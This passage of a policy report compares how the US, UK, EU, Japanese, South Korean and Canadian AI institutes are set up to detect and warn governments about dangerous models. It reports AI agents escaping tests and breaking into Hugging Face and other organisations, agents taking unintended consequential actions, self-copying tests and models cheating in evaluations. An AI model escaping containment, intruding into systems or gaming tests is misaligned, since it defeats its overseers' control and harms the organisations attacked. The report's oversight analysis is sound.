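Another part of the order may have a more lasting effect. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the abilities of today's frontier systems. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that only Congress can change the definition in statute, and that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public. But no statute sets CAISSI's tasks, and the order allows a later presidential action to replace its definition. If Trump adopted a definition that covered only the most capable general models, the institute's mandate to test "SI systems" might no longer include, say, a specialised model for designing proteins, even if its list of tasks stayed the same.

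In his UN speech, Trump also mocked claims that AI could "kill us all", though he said the government would monitor the technology. His mockery may discourage staff from raising an alarm more than the new name does, but neither legally binds them.

### The international network

The network of institutes changed its name in the same way in December 2025. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their founding mission statement, published in Canada as ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. After a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven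 forward* reported. Britain became its coordinator. The ten members, including the United States, stayed the same.

Some of the network's early work addressed particular harms. At the first meeting, members announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), along with a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST. They later ran a joint exercise testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

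Under the new name, members have concentrated on how to test. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they agreed in San Diego, including that evaluators should state their objectives before they begin and report their uncertainty. The members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. A warning depends on such a theory, because without one a tester can tell a minister that a score has doubled but can't explain why that matters.

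The members also have good reasons for their new emphasis. A doubling time is of little use if each institute measures it differently, and a false alarm from a badly designed test would make ministers less willing to listen to the next one. The network has also moved closer to the needs of decision-makers. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a French paper from the same period, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision their results will inform, and for whom. That is good preparation for giving a warning, but members have not made alerting one another, or anyone else, part of the network's stated purpose under either name.

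### What the institutes have worked on since

Ministers' lists matter less if staff ignore them, so the institutes' published work is a useful check. The examples below are sorted by subject.

| Subject | Before the renamings | Since the renamings |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological misuse | Joint British and American tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, late 2024 | UK AISI's measurements of cyber tasks |
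| Foreign models | Not a stated priority for either institute | CAISI's reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 |
| Synthetic content | American research funding, announced at the network's first meeting | No longer among the American institute's tasks |
| Models acting by themselves | UK AISI's early tests of agents; software and AI development in the joint tests | UK AISI's tests of whether models can copy themselves; American guidance on incidents during training and testing |
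| How to test | UK AISI's free testing software | NIST's work on the statistics of evaluations; CAISSI's on models that cheat in tests |

In Britain, UK AISI kept working on loss of control after "security" replaced "safety" in its name. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, and that summer it opened a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was reporting to Parliament on cases where AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. According to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the institute itself had reported one of them. The next month he asked the institute to help work out how to contain such incidents, and announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control"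 risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. The changes would cover near misses as well as serious incidents, which would help somebody who wanted to warn early. He also said that testers were examining the latest models "to identify risks early", as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

The British institute also continued to study AI's effects on society. Its end-of-2025 report on AI trends covered political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The evidence suggests that Kyle's promise of unchanged work was close to the truth, and that the renaming removed less than the press release implied.

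The American record is harder to judge, because CAISI publishes only some of what it does. Its publications follow Lutnick's list fairly closely. NIST's AI news page includes the DeepSeek evaluation and an agreement to help the government test AI it plans to buy. The titles on the page concern what existing models do and how to measure it, and none mentions a forecast of what future models will do.

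Autonomy has come back in one form, the practices CAISSI has published for handling incidents while developers train and test models. The subject was under discussion before the summer's incidents made it urgent. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's early thinking on incident response, which the administration's AI Action Plan had called for. This work is sensible, but it prepares people to respond after a system has failed. An institute could do it well and never tell a minister that failures were about to become more frequent.

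A small budget may also be keeping the list short. When Carson welcomed CAISI in 2025, he said the challenge for Congress was to give it enough resources and authority. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, later put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million a year and estimated that it would need at least $84 million to carry out the AI Action Plan's tasks on preparing for AI. With less than a fifth of that amount, a director would probably fund the tasks her superiors had named before any subjects they had left out.

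## What can the EU AI Office do about a dangerous model, and whom must it tell?

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office can do more with a dangerous finding than pass it on. Its staff can demand documents from developers and test their models. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can make a developer take a model off the EU market and fine it for refusing. The Office's duty to warn is less clear. Nearly all of the EU's rules on alerts concern how information reaches the Office, rather than what it must pass on.

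### The founding decision

The European Commission created the Office while the AI Act was still a proposal. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which is still in force, puts the Office inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and subjects it to that department's annual management plan. The Office's head therefore answers to a director-general, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. About 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

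One of the Office's tasks is "monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks stemming from general-purpose AI models." A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, like the models behind ChatGPT. Of all the founding texts, the monitoring task comes closest to the British institute's original mission of minimising surprise. British ministers have since reworded that mission, but the Commission has kept this task. The Office must also follow how AI technology develops in general, so if an official noticed that models were improving much faster than planners had assumed, looking into it would be part of her job.

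It is unclear whether the Office would have to tell anyone. The Decision asks it to "raise awareness about emerging risks" in other Commission departments, but the phrase comes at the end of a clause about helping those departments use AI, and it has no trigger or deadline. An annual presentation would probably satisfy it. The only alerts the Decision mentions are those that outside scientists send to the Office.

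### Which models are dangerous enough?

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, its class for the most capable general-purpose models. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This is hard to measure, so under Article 51 regulators presume that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it.

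Article 52 obliges the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. An invented training run shows how early this can be. A developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the daily total is

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^23 operations.

At that rate, training reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations in just under 29 days. If training starts on 1 September and lasts 90 days, the developer crosses the threshold late on 29 September and finishes at the end of November with about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Even on the most lenient reading, the notice is due by 13 October, more than six weeks before the model is finished. The proper deadline is earlier, because legislators noted in the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, that developers allocate computing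 power in advance and so know that they will cross the threshold. If the company approved this run on 3 August, the notice was due on 17 August, before training had begun.

No other provision in the laws behind the six institutes gives a government such early notice of a new model. But the notice reveals little about what the model will be able to do, because the developer only has to show that the model meets the condition. Outside estimates put even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the threshold, so the Commission mostly learns from a notice today that somebody is training another large model. The duty is the same for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations and one twenty times larger.

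The threshold also measures computing power, which is only a rough guide to ability, so a capability jump from better methods could fail to trigger the presumption. If the developer found a way to build the same model with a quarter of the computing, the run would total about 7.8 × 10^24 operations and the presumption would not apply. The developer would still have to notify if the model matched the most advanced ones, but it would judge that for itself, without a numerical threshold. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, although that takes time too.

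The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, based on criteria listed in an annex, such as the model's size, how many people use it and how well it works without human direction. The developer of a designated model must assess and reduce risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the Office, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. A developer whose model has crossed the threshold can argue that it is an exception, and one whose model the Commission designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

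Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

### The scientists' alert

Outside scientists can also raise a risk that a developer has not reported or the Office has missed. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed the 60 independent experts on the AI Act's scientific panel, including Yoshua Bengio. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a qualified alert, a formal and reasoned warning about a general-purpose model. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that the model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

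Suspicion is a low standard of proof. In the hypothetical water-treatment example, a single unrepeated test would probably be enough, and the panel would not need to show that the model had found the way in by itself. But the alert must concern a particular model and include a contact point for its developer. The letter that UK AISI's directors sent to Burnham would not have qualified, because it was about the pace of AI progress as a whole. A panel worried about the general trend could say so in an ordinary opinion, but the Office would not have to answer it by any deadline.

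Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), any panel member may start preparing an alert without the Commission's permission. Issuing it requires the agreement of at least a simple majority of all members, which is 31 people on a panel of 60. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, unless the panel's rules include a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. The panel can add such a procedure to its own rules.

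Members who want to act alone face two more problems. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the Office requests, so a member who drafts an alert on her own initiative is unpaid. She may also struggle to get evidence. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but only a member appointed to lead a task can make the request, and a third of the panel (20 people) must authorise it first. The Office can then refuse if it thinks the request unnecessary or disproportionate. A member who hears a rumour from inside a company might therefore find it very hard to gather enough evidence for an alert.

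Before the Commission chose the panel, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, pointed out in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that member states had pressed for national quotas. Four-fifths of the seats go to people from the EU and its close trading partners, with at least one expert per country where a suitable candidate applies. Zenner feared that this would bring in generalists who knew little about frontier models. If he was right, a minority of specialists could see a danger and fail to persuade 31 colleagues in time. But a majority vote guards against alarms that reflect one scientist's pet concern, and the regulation lets the Commission depart from the quota if it would leave gaps in expertise.

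Once the Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks start when that information arrives. Before it takes any measure, it must tell the European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

In the water-treatment example, a panel member who heard about the break-in on Friday would have ten days to draft the alert, win the vote and wait for the Office. The model could come out before the Office's two weeks were up. An alert works better for a model already in use or one whose release is months away.

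### From a question to a recall

The Office can act without an alert. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Before sending the formal request, officials can discuss the problem with the developer in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate the risk directly, particularly after an alert. Officials can demand access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts, some of them from the panel.

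Article 93, the strongest provision, lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined, so they work much like orders. Developers have a right to be heard and normally get at least ten working days to respond, although officials can shorten this in urgent cases.

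Recall would work best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. The developer of an open model can take down the official copy but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, so a warning before release would be more useful than any order afterwards.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

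All these provisions use the word "may", and the Act does not specify when the Commission should use its extensive powers over a dangerous model. If an evaluation showed that a model could shut down water-treatment plants, the Commission could order a recall the same month, or it could decide that a private conversation with the developer was better.

### Who hears about it?

The table applies the five tests to the provisions that come closest to a duty to warn.

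| Provision | Who is bound | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large model (Article 52) | The developer | The model meets the condition for systemic risk, or will | The Commission | Two weeks | Fine |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Nobody, since the panel "may" alert | Reason to suspect a concrete risk or an unlisted systemic-risk model | The AI Office | None | None |
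| Notice of action after an alert (Article 90) | The AI Office | A decision to use its powers | The AI Board | Before it acts | None stated |
| Consultation on an evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office | A plan to evaluate a model | The AI Board | Before it evaluates | None stated |
| List of systemic-risk models (Article 52) | The Commission | The model joins the class | The public | None, but the list must stay up to date | None stated |

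Only the first has all five elements, and it binds companies. Neither the AI Act nor the founding Decision requires anyone in the Office to tell Commissioner Virkkunen anything. In practice she would usually find out, because the Act gives the Commission the powers to designate a model, restrict it or fine its developer, and her department would prepare the papers. But the Commission can delegate routine decisions to senior officials. And if the Office has found something but not yet proposed a decision, whether she finds out depends on the habits of DG CONNECT.

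The AI Board comes closest to being a named recipient. Through it, 27 governments learn when the Office is about to act on an alert or evaluate a model, but the Office's decision to act triggers this notice, whether or not it has found a danger. The implementing regulation requires the Office to give the panel its reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, and to report regularly to the Board on such requests. Oddly, there is no similar rule for closing an alert. The Office could therefore receive a warning that 31 scientists had voted for, decide within two weeks to do nothing, and have no clear obligation to tell any government about the warning.

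However, the Board's tasks under the Act include receiving member states' opinions on qualified alerts, and governments can hardly give an opinion on an alert they don't know about. A lawyer for a member state could argue that the Office must therefore share every alert, including those it closes. The argument is reasonable, but it would be much stronger if the Act stated the duty explicitly. The Office also runs the Board's secretariat, so its own staff prepare the Board's meetings and papers.

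The European Parliament has no role in the alert procedure. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must report to Parliament and the Council by August 2028 on whether the Office has enough powers and resources. That report is useful for oversight but far too slow to serve as a warning. Members can also ask the Commission questions, which the EU treaties oblige it to answer. This works well when someone outside the Commission already suspects a problem, but members are unlikely to ask about a model they have never heard of.

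The Commission's clearest duty to the public is to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list shows which models are among the most capable, but not what the Office found when testing them. The scientific panel is more open. Its secretariat must publish the conclusions of any hearing the panel holds, and must publish the panel's opinions unless they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing while they prepare an alert. Because the conclusions are public, this may be the quickest official way for a worried scientist on the panel to get a danger discussed openly. Members cannot take confidential information to the press, and the Commission can dismiss them if they disclose it.

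If the Office failed to tell the Board something the Act required it to, a member state or Parliament could bring an action for failure to act in the EU's Court of Justice. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act and wait up to two months for a response. The action is available only for a breach of a duty, so it would not help if the Commission chose not to recall a model or warn the public.

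EU law does provide for warnings about some other dangers. Governments must alert each other to serious epidemics, for instance, and a European board can issue warnings about risks to the financial system. Since legislators knew how to write a duty to warn others, the lack of one in the AI Act is harder to see as an oversight, though they may have assumed that a regulator with strong powers would use them.

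### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Office could engage with developers only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Europe's Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The complaint was a little unfair, because Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, and that both companies had briefed them, as Reuters reported in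 The Financial Express. But it does show that informing the Commission is not the same as informing anyone else.

The first formal requests for information followed within weeks, probably on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by the 26th, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some of the requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published them. Others asked developers of the most advanced models about safety. According to Nemko Digital, the Commission wanted to know how they protect models from theft by people or other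 AI systems, and what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations.

These questions were all about whether companies were complying with the Act, which is what Article 91 is for, and none were about what a model might be able to do next year. A regulator could still learn a good deal about future dangers from the answers, particularly from the evaluators' recommendations, but only if it looked for that information.

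The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

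The case has exposed a weakness in the Act that matters for early warning. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so some lawyers say the incidents fall outside it. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official disagreed in part, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Even if the courts accept this reading, the Office could apply the rules only after an escape. In the water-treatment example, where the model has stayed inside its test environment and not been released, the Office would have only the developer's two-week notice and whatever the developer chose to show it. By mid-autumn the Commission had found no breach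 and imposed no sanction over the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A duty to warn ministers would not have helped with the cases the Commission learned of from the press, because the Office can't pass on what it doesn't know.

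The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in summer 2026, does not appear to have altered the 10^25 threshold or the panel's alert, or to have given the Office a duty to warn. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also gave the Office's small staff more to enforce by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December, and the Office shares enforcement with national authorities, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. Under Article 75a, which was not in the 2024 text, officials can inspect companies' premises and interview people when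 they investigate certain AI systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model.

The Office has also opened complaint channels and a tool that lets whistleblowers report anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An engineer who knows that her employer's new model is dangerous can now safely tell the Office, which decides what to do next, as it does with an alert.

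By early December 2026 there was no public record of a qualified alert, or of the Commission designating a model on its own initiative. But Virkkunen spoke to the panel on 9 October about the summer's incidents, and Punto Informatico reported that the Office had followed the panel's advice in sending its requests. Scientists who already have the Office's attention have less reason to organise a formal vote.

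The panel may also have sent an alert that nobody outside has heard about. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either. One article of the regulation treats preparing alerts as one of the panel's ordinary tasks, whose results the secretariat would normally publish, while another lists alerts separately from those tasks. If alerts are separate, the Office could receive one and close it two weeks later without the public ever finding out.

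## Do the Japanese, South Korean and Canadian institutes have a warning task?

None of the texts that created the Japanese, South Korean and Canadian institutes requires their staff to alert the government to a dangerous model. These countries also have nothing like the qualified alert in the EU's AI Act. All three governments founded their institutes in 2024, mainly to study how to test AI. But the Japanese staff have far better access to security officials than the other two institutes' staff, and the South Korean government could add a duty to warn more easily than the other two governments.

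| | Japan | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 |
| Legal basis | Government announcement | Government decision, then Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | 2024 budget and a government announcement |
| Main work | Testing methods, standards, international cooperation | Research and analysis of AI safety risks | Research on the risks of advanced AI, and tools to reduce them |
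| Minister | Economy and digital ministers oversee the host agency; the AI strategy minister coordinates policy | Bae Kyung-hoon, science minister and deputy prime minister | Evan Solomon, AI minister |
| Security bodies with a formal role | National Security Secretariat, cyber office, police, defence ministry | None in Article 12 | None among the three bodies that run it |

### Japan

The government gave the Japanese institute three provisional responsibilities at the start. According to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a press release from the economy ministry (METI), staff were to research criteria and standards for safety tests, study testing methods, and cooperate with institutes abroad. The list didn't include testing any particular model or telling anyone what they found.

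The institute now describes its first role as supporting the government. That could include warnings, but AISI Japan's slides *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) describe the support as research on safety, testing methods and standards.

The institute's strongest asset is its contact with security officials. Two weeks after the institute's launch, the government set up a council of ministries to work out AI safety policy. The council's charter, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (内閣府 [Cabinet Office], 2024), lists as members the institute's director and senior officials from the National Security Secretariat, the government's cybersecurity centre, the police and the defence ministry. If the director found that a model could break into water-treatment plants, as in the invented example, she would already know which officials to contact. The charter also lets members settle by agreement how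 the council works, so they could arguably adopt a rule on urgent findings without going to parliament.

So far the council has met to discuss policy. Its first meeting lasted 35 minutes, according to the minutes, 内閣府's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024). Sanae Takaichi, then the science policy minister and now prime minister, asked the ministries to share what they knew and lend the institute staff. The council met again in June 2024, then not until March 2025. At the pace UK AISI measured in early 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would more than triple in that time.

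The institute's organisation chart shows the council giving it the government's policy and the institute reporting back on its plans and results. Those results would include an alarming test, so the ministries would hear about it eventually. The chart shows who receives the reports, but not what would require a warning or how soon it must be given. The institute's yearly safety report has the same weakness.

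It is also less clear than it should be who at Japan's institute would phone in a warning. The director, Akiko Murakami, told the council's first meeting that she would do the job alongside her post at an insurance company, and in July 2026 she was still an executive in the same group. She has deputies, one of whom runs the secretariat, so a finding need not wait for her. But many of the staff are on loan from ministries and private companies, according to AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025). An official on loan might tell their home ministry first, which could be quicker than the formal route, while an engineer on loan from a company that sells AI might hesitate to tell anyone.

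### Japan's AI law and the plan to expand the institute

Japan's AI law has been fully in force since 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, but gave the institute no tasks. Article 16 comes closest to a warning provision. According to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), it requires the government to gather information on trends in AI, analyse cases in which people's rights were infringed, and give businesses and others guidance, advice and information based on what it learns.

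Japanese officials have a legal duty to watch AI's progress. But Article 16 is about informing people outside government, and it doesn't specify when these officials must alert the prime minister. The headquarters has a coordinating council chaired by the AI strategy minister, with members from the National Security Secretariat, the casino regulator and the Imperial Household Agency. A group this broad can coordinate policy, but it would be slow to handle an emergency.

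Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and had to start revising it about six months later because AI had improved faster than expected, Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reported. The newspaper linked the change to the model Anthropic announced in April, which was very good at finding security flaws. The revision, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, calls for Japan to work with foreign governments and AI developers to substantially expand the capabilities of its AI safety institute, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

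Under the draft that Asia Today described, the institute would test how good models are at cyber tasks, and the government would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix flaws sooner. In effect, the testers would warn the government, which would warn the companies whose products are at risk. This depends on the testers passing on their results in time, and the published accounts of the plan mention no deadline.

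Japan may adopt a stricter law. On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group circulated an outline of rules for AI that could cause serious disruption, for example by helping with cyberattacks or chemical and biological terrorism, or by behaving unexpectedly. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and the government could penalise those that ignored its orders or demands for information. The rules would cover foreign companies if enough people in Japan used their AI. The working group argued that the government needed to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm had happened or seemed likely. It also noted that some companies had refused to cooperate with a government survey under Article 16.

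How much warning the law would give depends on what triggers a report. Google asked the group to limit any reporting rule to incidents that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. That would save companies from filing reports on false alarms, but the government would learn of a danger only after it had caused serious damage. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules, including a risk report every six months.

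The group also wants the law to expand the institute's role, which it had not proposed a week earlier. But the outline doesn't explain how far the role should grow or set a date for sending a bill to parliament, so the drafters have a good opportunity to add a duty to warn. They already have to define serious harm for companies, and one more clause could require the institute to tell the AI strategy minister when a test suggests that such harm is likely. Without that clause, the institute's staff could know that a model is dangerous and have no obligation to mention it, even though a company could face penalties for ignoring the government's questions about the same danger.

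### South Korea

South Korea's institute is the only one of the six that a statute names as a safety research body. The EU AI Office also has a legal basis, but as a regulator. The South Korean government opened the institute in November 2024 inside a state research centre for electronics and telecommunications, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the science minister can run the institute to research and analyse AI safety risks and work with others on them. The Act took effect in January 2026, and an amended version keeps the institute in Article 12 (Ministry of Science and ICT 2026).

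Article 12 defines the purpose of the institute's work as securing AI safety by "protecting people's lives", in the English translation quoted by CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*, along with their bodies and property. As the Assembly passed it in December 2024, the article then lists the institute's tasks:

- defining and analysing risks to AI safety
- researching AI safety policy
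- researching criteria and methods for safety tests
- researching safety technology and standards
- international cooperation
- helping to make AI systems safe under Article 32, which sets duties for developers of the largest models
- other AI safety work assigned by presidential decree

None of these tasks is to alert the government. Analysing a risk and researching policy both produce information a minister would want, but staff could do both without sending the minister any of it. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, wanted oversight based on how models perform in practice. Four months before the Act took effect, its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urged legislators to amend the article so that the institute could test models already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. The institute would still detect most dangers after a model's release, but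 the public could notice if the reports stopped.

The main advantage of a statute is that ministers can't narrow an institute's subject by announcement alone, as Peter Kyle did when he removed bias from the British institute's work and Howard Lutnick did when he left loss of control off the American list. A South Korean minister who disliked talk of losing control over AI could cut funding for research on it, but he would need the Assembly's approval to remove threats to people's lives from the definition. He still has some freedom, because the Act says he "may" operate the institute, not that he must.

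A list of tasks can also discourage a warning. An official in Seoul who didn't want to phone the minister could point out that legislators listed the institute's tasks and that warnings aren't among them. Her colleagues could reply that analysing a deadly risk is pointless if nobody hears the analysis, but she would not have broken a rule. The British founding paper, by contrast, committed the institute to sharing its findings, though only vaguely.

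The last item on the list offers a simple way to settle that argument. Without a vote in the Assembly, the President could issue a decree giving the institute the task of alerting the science minister within a set time when a test crossed a set threshold. A later president could remove the task by decree, but decrees are public, so people outside government would see the change. That is more protection than a British institute would get from a private letter.

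A warning from the institute would need few steps to reach a senior minister. The research centre that hosts the institute is under the science ministry, whose minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also deputy prime minister. The Act also provides for a council on national AI strategy, which Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes as the central decision-making body. The President chairs it, and most of its members come from the private sector, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Such a council can bring industry's views to the President, but it would be an awkward place to discuss a secret flaw in one company's unreleased model. The Act excludes AI developed solely for defence or national security, so Article 12 gives the institute no role in testing military models.

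A duty to warn would achieve little without enough people to find the dangers. In September 2026 only six staff at the South Korean institute did technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Its budget and computing power were far below those of the British, American and Japanese institutes. If six people have to test new models from several developers, they will test each one lightly or skip some.

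The South Korean government has also had to change its plans after a jump in AI capabilities. In June 2025 it started a competition to build Korean models about 95 percent as good as the best in the world. By October 2026 it was splitting the project in two, and its budget proposal for the next year included 4.7 trillion won for a separate programme to build frontier models. The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, asked, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" and said the gap with the best models had widened since April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

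A larger institute might not have predicted it either. But officials had tied their target to the performance of the best models, so they needed someone to tell them when those models started improving faster. In May and June the ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who agreed that the country needed investment on an entirely different scale. Article 12 would allow the institute to do the same analysis, but it doesn't require staff to track the most advanced models or to tell the minister when his assumptions are outdated.

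### Canada

Canada's stated goal for its institute comes closer to a warning task than the Japanese and South Korean lists do. According to ISED, the industry ministry that leads it, the institute advances the science of AI safety so that governments know enough about the risks of advanced AI to act on them. These risks include systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. As in Britain, though, the goal relies on science to inform ministers and doesn't specify who should tell them about a particular danger, or when.

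The Government of Canada's 2024 *Question Period Note*, a briefing to help the minister answer MPs, linked Canada's institute to international worries about AI capabilities that "continue to evolve unpredictably." The 2026 note describes the institute's purpose as advancing scientific understanding of the risks and providing tools to address them.

The Canadian government divided the work among three organisations, which makes the reporting line harder to follow. The institute had an initial budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, received 27 million to run a stream of research led by outside scientists. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, oversees a second stream, according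 to Academica's *Canada launches AI-focused institute*. The Logic reported that this stream's subjects include cybersecurity.

A professor with a CIFAR grant doesn't work for the minister and would normally publish a discovery. If she found that a model could hack into water-treatment plants, a paper could take months, and publishing too early might help attackers. A scientist at the National Research Council is a public employee and could report it to ISED through her managers. The minister would eventually find out in both cases, but how soon might depend on which stream funded the work.

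No statute covers any of this. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It would have required companies to notify the minister when a high-impact AI system had caused material harm or was likely to, and it would have let the minister publish information about a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Canadian legislators have therefore already considered wording for a company's duty to warn and a minister's power to warn. The bill gave the institute no role in either, because it was introduced more than two years before the institute existed.

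In 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the institute a more direct role, but only after a mass shooting. On 10 February a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier for misusing its models in connection with violence but had not told the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and give his office expert technical advice, as Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported. By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

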